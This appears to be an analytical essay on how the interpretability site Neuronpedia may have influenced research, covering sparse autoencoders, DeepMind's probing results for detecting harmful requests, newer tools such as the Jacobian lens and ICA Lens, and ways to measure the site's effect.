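A preference for readable features can also change how researchers train SAEs. Smith and colleagues altered the sparsity penalty to discourage features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens, which often seem uninterpretable. This removed most such features but made reconstruction slightly worse. Label scores stayed about the same or improved when the researchers gave common features more weight. A reader objected that some of these features might reflect real structure in the model, in which case splitting them into rarer ones could improve the scores while making the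 SAE less faithful to the model. The researchers agreed this was plausible and said they would have checked further if they had continued the work.

The choice of example texts matters too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on the phrase "living room". In English, its activation predicted almost perfectly whether a sentence contained the phrase, with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The feature was also more active on the English phrase than on any of its translations into 15 other languages. A page with only English examples would support the label "living rooms" without showing that the feature might depend on the language.

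None of this shows that Neuronpedia changed anyone's standard of evidence. The page design came from Anthropic, and similar pages would probably have spread through McDougall's open-source code even without Neuronpedia. A direct test would show researchers the same features in different layouts and compare their conclusions, but no such experiment seems to exist.

### Featured releases

Neuronpedia's home page marks nine releases as featured, according to a copy from 28 November 2026:

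| Organisation | Number | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 3 | Jacobian lens, HeadVis, natural language autoencoders |
| Anthropic Fellows | 2 | Assistant Axis, Circuit Tracer |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 |
| OpenMOSS, Fudan University | 1 | Circuit tracing with attention |
| Adam Karvonen and Can Rager | 1 | SAE Bench |

Seven of the nine come from Anthropic, its Fellows programme or Google DeepMind. The home page lists 28 other releases. ICA Lens, the MLP neurons and a project from the MIT Media Lab are tagged "Community", and a release from OpenAI is tagged "Beta". The SAEs from Alibaba, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Apollo Research have no tag.

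Anthropic helps fund the site and has five places on the list, but the list alone can't show whether money played a part. Anthropic's releases also include some of the most capable tools on the site, and Google DeepMind has two places even though the home page doesn't name it as a supporter.

It is also unclear whether featuring a release makes people use it more. Neuronpedia doesn't publish visitor numbers for individual releases. Even with them, comparing featured releases with others would be misleading, because the team presumably features releases it already expects to interest people.

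### Google DeepMind's negative results

The dispute over SAEs is a better test of the site's influence. Neuronpedia was reorganised around SAEs in 2024, and a year later several studies found them less useful than researchers had hoped. If hosting strongly affects the field, it might have kept people working on SAEs despite these findings.

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar kinds of requests. A probe that uses the whole activation vector can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while one that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to.

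They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

1. They collected harmful requests and harmless ones, and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests.
2. They also put harmful text into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it.
3. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, using either the model's activations or SAE features.
4. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

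Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new examples, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on new ones.

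SAEs did help find a mistake in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, and one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers corrected this before running the main comparison, which also helped the linear probes, since they might otherwise have learned the same false clue.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Their team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. They were persuaded by the probing results combined with studies, including AxBench on steering, in which SAEs did poorly at other tasks.

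### A wider test of probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. To imitate the choice a researcher would face in practice, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the model's activations for each task and picked the one that did best on a validation set. They then added SAE probes to the options, picked again, and checked whether the new choice did better on separate test data.

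With plenty of training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that they thought would favour SAEs:

| Difficulty | What they changed |
| --- | --- |
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
| Unequal groups | Between 5% and 95% positive examples |
| Wrong answers in the training data | Up to 50% of them reversed |
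| Unfamiliar test data | Translations, altered names and other changes, on eight tasks |

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. For the last two, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression, because they could no longer use validation data to choose the best method.

One apparent success for SAE probes shrank when they were compared with stronger ordinary probes. When both kinds of probe used only the activations at the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks when they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a method similar to attention, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

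SAEs had one more encouraging result, on a well-known dataset of sentences for testing grammar. A single feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe, but an ordinary probe could also reveal that the dataset had errors.

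### How other researchers replied

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, and didn't really test SAEs. Even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that work better on new data, because relying on only a few concepts might not help. He also argued that when a simple method does as well as an SAE, the result often counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

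One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to linear probes, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Safety researchers also need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that can't detect it is less valuable whatever the reason.

Another reader questioned whether the two methods were meant to find the same thing. A probe learns the concept of harm used by the people who labelled the data, while an SAE is supposed to find concepts that the model uses. If the model's concept of harm is slightly different, a probe should match the human labels better even if the SAE has correctly identified the model's concept. The reader suggested testing whether each method could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of SAEs.

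A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* made a similar point about the larger study, in which Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task. The commenter argued that if the model represented a concept clearly only at some other layer, even an ideal SAE would do badly, while an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues. Someone replied that testing several layers would be fairer, but predicted that it would make little difference.

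By the end of the discussion, the two sides were fairly close. Marks was happy to treat SAEs as an advanced way of grouping activations, and one of DeepMind's researchers thought SAEs could suggest useful hypotheses about a model's behaviour. But the same researcher doubted that they did this better than other methods, particularly those that don't need a large upfront investment.

### Did hosting keep attention on SAEs?

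Training an SAE is expensive, but Neuronpedia hosts SAEs that others have already trained, processed and labelled. An SAE can therefore be the most convenient choice for a visitor even if another method would have been cheaper for the field as a whole.

The site's team was also making SAEs more than a year after Google DeepMind warned of overinvestment. Of the 14 SAEs announced in June 2026, the home page credits six to Chanin, who helps write the site's newsletter. These cover versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

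But Neuronpedia also made it easier to criticise SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used its labels to choose an SAE for a test that SAEs lost, and AxBench took its concepts from the site. In that respect, the site did what *Announcing Neuronpedia* had promised it would do if SAEs turned out badly.

Laboratories that don't need the site have also continued to use SAEs. In June 2026, Anthropic still called them "a valuable tool" for studying its own models, whose weights aren't available to Neuronpedia. Alibaba released a collection of SAEs for its Qwen models, dated May 2026 on Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page. Neuronpedia's hosting can't explain why Anthropic kept using SAEs internally, and is at most part of the reason Alibaba trained its own. It probably had more influence on researchers with small budgets, who would otherwise have had to train an SAE themselves.

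### What the site added in 2026

Most of the major tools Neuronpedia added in 2026 don't depend on SAEs, which suggests that SAEs weren't its overriding priority. They include the Assistant Axis, natural language autoencoders, and tools for studying attention heads, word predictions, statistically unusual directions and individual neurons.

HeadVis, a tool from Anthropic, shows what attention heads do. When it launched on Neuronpedia in June 2026, it covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. For each head, it shows several measurements and which earlier tokens the head reads from. Lin and Chanin used it to find an induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. When the name of the beetle species *Glenea anticepunctata* appears a second time, the head uses the first occurrence to help predict the next token. Users can search for heads by sorting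 them on such measurements instead of opening every page.

The launch also showed how a shared page can mislead researchers. In June, Lin and Chanin counted 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, eight in each of 24 layers. In July, they reported that Qwen 3.5 models have full attention only in every fourth layer, and that the site had numbered the layers incorrectly. With full attention in six layers, the model would have only 48 full-attention heads. Anyone who cited a head by number in the meantime might have given the wrong layer.

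**The Jacobian lens** shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The method improves on the logit lens by first estimating how the remaining layers would change the vector:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

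Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table showing how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in the earlier vector changes slightly. E denotes the average of these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts. A table from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the way it happens to use the idea in that prompt.

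To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this average table and then scores every word in the usual way:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the table of output tokens, norm is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and the output tokens "web" and "spider" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. If the rows of J are (0.2, 1.0) and (0.8, 0.1), then Jh = (1.6, 2.5), so before rescaling "web" scores 1.6 and "spider" scores 2.5. The later layers tend to turn this activation into "spider", which the logit lens does not show.

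The site's own demonstration uses a similar case, in which a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" appears at the top of the lens, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

The lens needs no SAE and no labels, but it can only name concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. It also keeps the site's focus on what a model represents. A comment under *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them.

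**ICA Lens** (Liu and Han) uses independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals, to search for a compact set of directions along which activations are as far from a bell curve as possible. Activations along a random direction roughly follow a bell curve, while those along a meaningful direction are more likely to be near zero on most tokens and far from zero on a few. One measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and about 95 for a direction whose value is 1 on one token in 100 and 0 on the rest.

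Independent component analysis (ICA) needs far fewer directions than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and doesn't require training a large dictionary. In tests that classify texts using a few directions at a time, ICA did about as well as public SAEs. The directions the two methods find overlap only partly. One ICA direction in GPT-2 Small has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with its closest SAE feature, but many have only weak or moderate matches. In a sentence about a bank, SAE features tended to be active on one or two tokens, while ICA directions changed more gradually across related words such as "deposit" and "cash".

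ICA Lens arrived on the site in November 2026 together with the **MLP neurons**, which don't depend on SAEs either.

These additions make it unlikely that Neuronpedia has locked the field into SAEs. They are weaker evidence that it hasn't locked the field into studying single units, because visitors can still look up neurons, attention heads, ICA directions and Jacobian lens vectors one at a time. This suits a site built from pages. Circuit tracing is the main exception.

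### Does the site follow the laboratories?

Another explanation is that laboratories decide what to study and Neuronpedia follows them. The dates mostly support this:

| Tool or model | First release | On Neuronpedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit tracing | Anthropic's papers, March 2025 | May 2025 |
| Circuit tracing for Qwen3 4B | Transcoders from Anthropic Fellows, 2025 | August 2025 |
| Jacobian lens | Anthropic, 6 July 2026 | The same week |
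| ICA Lens | Liu and Han, June 2026 | November 2026 |

Lin wrote that the site could expand beyond Gemma 2 2B "thanks to the availability" of transcoders for Qwen3 4B. The site's choice of model therefore depended on which transcoders the Anthropic Fellows had trained.

The Jacobian lens was on the site within days, while ICA Lens took about five months. The difference probably reflects an arrangement with Anthropic before the Jacobian lens was released, and may also reflect how much interest each method attracted. People could already use ICA Lens through Liu and Han's own website for exploring results. Still, work from a laboratory that collaborates with Neuronpedia seems to reach Neuronpedia's users sooner.

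However, some of the material on Neuronpedia doesn't come from the models' makers. Chanin trained SAEs for models whose makers hadn't supplied any, and the home page credits Neuronpedia itself with releasing MLP neurons. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin also published a one-question poll that asked which models researchers use and which ones the site should add. At the time, the site ran more than 20 models for live experiments. The July newsletter doesn't give the poll's results, so it is hard to tell whether later additions followed them. A poll of the site's readers would also tend to miss people who don't use it because it lacks the model they need.

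Anthropic chose to develop the Jacobian lens, but Neuronpedia made it available to people who would never have fitted one themselves. If the site mainly publishes what a few laboratories produce, it could strengthen those laboratories' influence over what other researchers ask, even if Neuronpedia's developers choose none of the questions themselves.

### How to measure the effect

Neuronpedia's effect on which models researchers study would be the easiest to measure. Someone could count the interpretability papers that use a model before and after the site adds it. Because a model may become more popular for other reasons, they would also need to compare the change with that for a similar model the site doesn't host.

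These numbers are invented:

| | Year before hosting | Year after hosting | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | 10 of 200 papers (5%) | 30 of 300 papers (10%) | +5 points |
| Similar model, not hosted | 8 of 200 papers (4%) | 18 of 300 papers (6%) | +2 points |

The estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both models would have gained the same share of papers if the site had hosted neither.

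That assumption is doubtful here because Neuronpedia tends to add models that people already want to study. A model also often arrives on the site at about the same time as its SAEs become public, so if more papers then use it, the cause could be the SAEs rather than the hosting. The two models should therefore both have public SAEs, and their shares should have moved in parallel for some time before the site added one of them.

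The same researchers also choose between the two models. If three of the 300 later papers switched from the unhosted model to the hosted one, the unhosted model's share would fall by one percentage point and the hosted model's would rise by one. The calculation would count this as an effect of two points.

Comparing layers within one model would avoid some of these problems. Neuronpedia sometimes adds pages for only part of a collection, as when it covered four layers of Gemma 3 4B. The same laboratory releases the SAEs for a model's hosted and unhosted layers, often on the same date. If papers use the hosted layers much more after the pages appear, the pages are a likely cause, unless the laboratory had already recommended those layers.

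To find out whether the site changes what researchers ask, someone would also have to classify papers by their unit of study, such as features, neurons, attention heads or whole circuits. This matters more than counting the models or layers studied. The November 2026 release of neurons is a good test case because its date is known and many of the same models already had feature pages. If hosting matters, the share of papers about neurons should rise faster for the models in that release than for similar models outside it.
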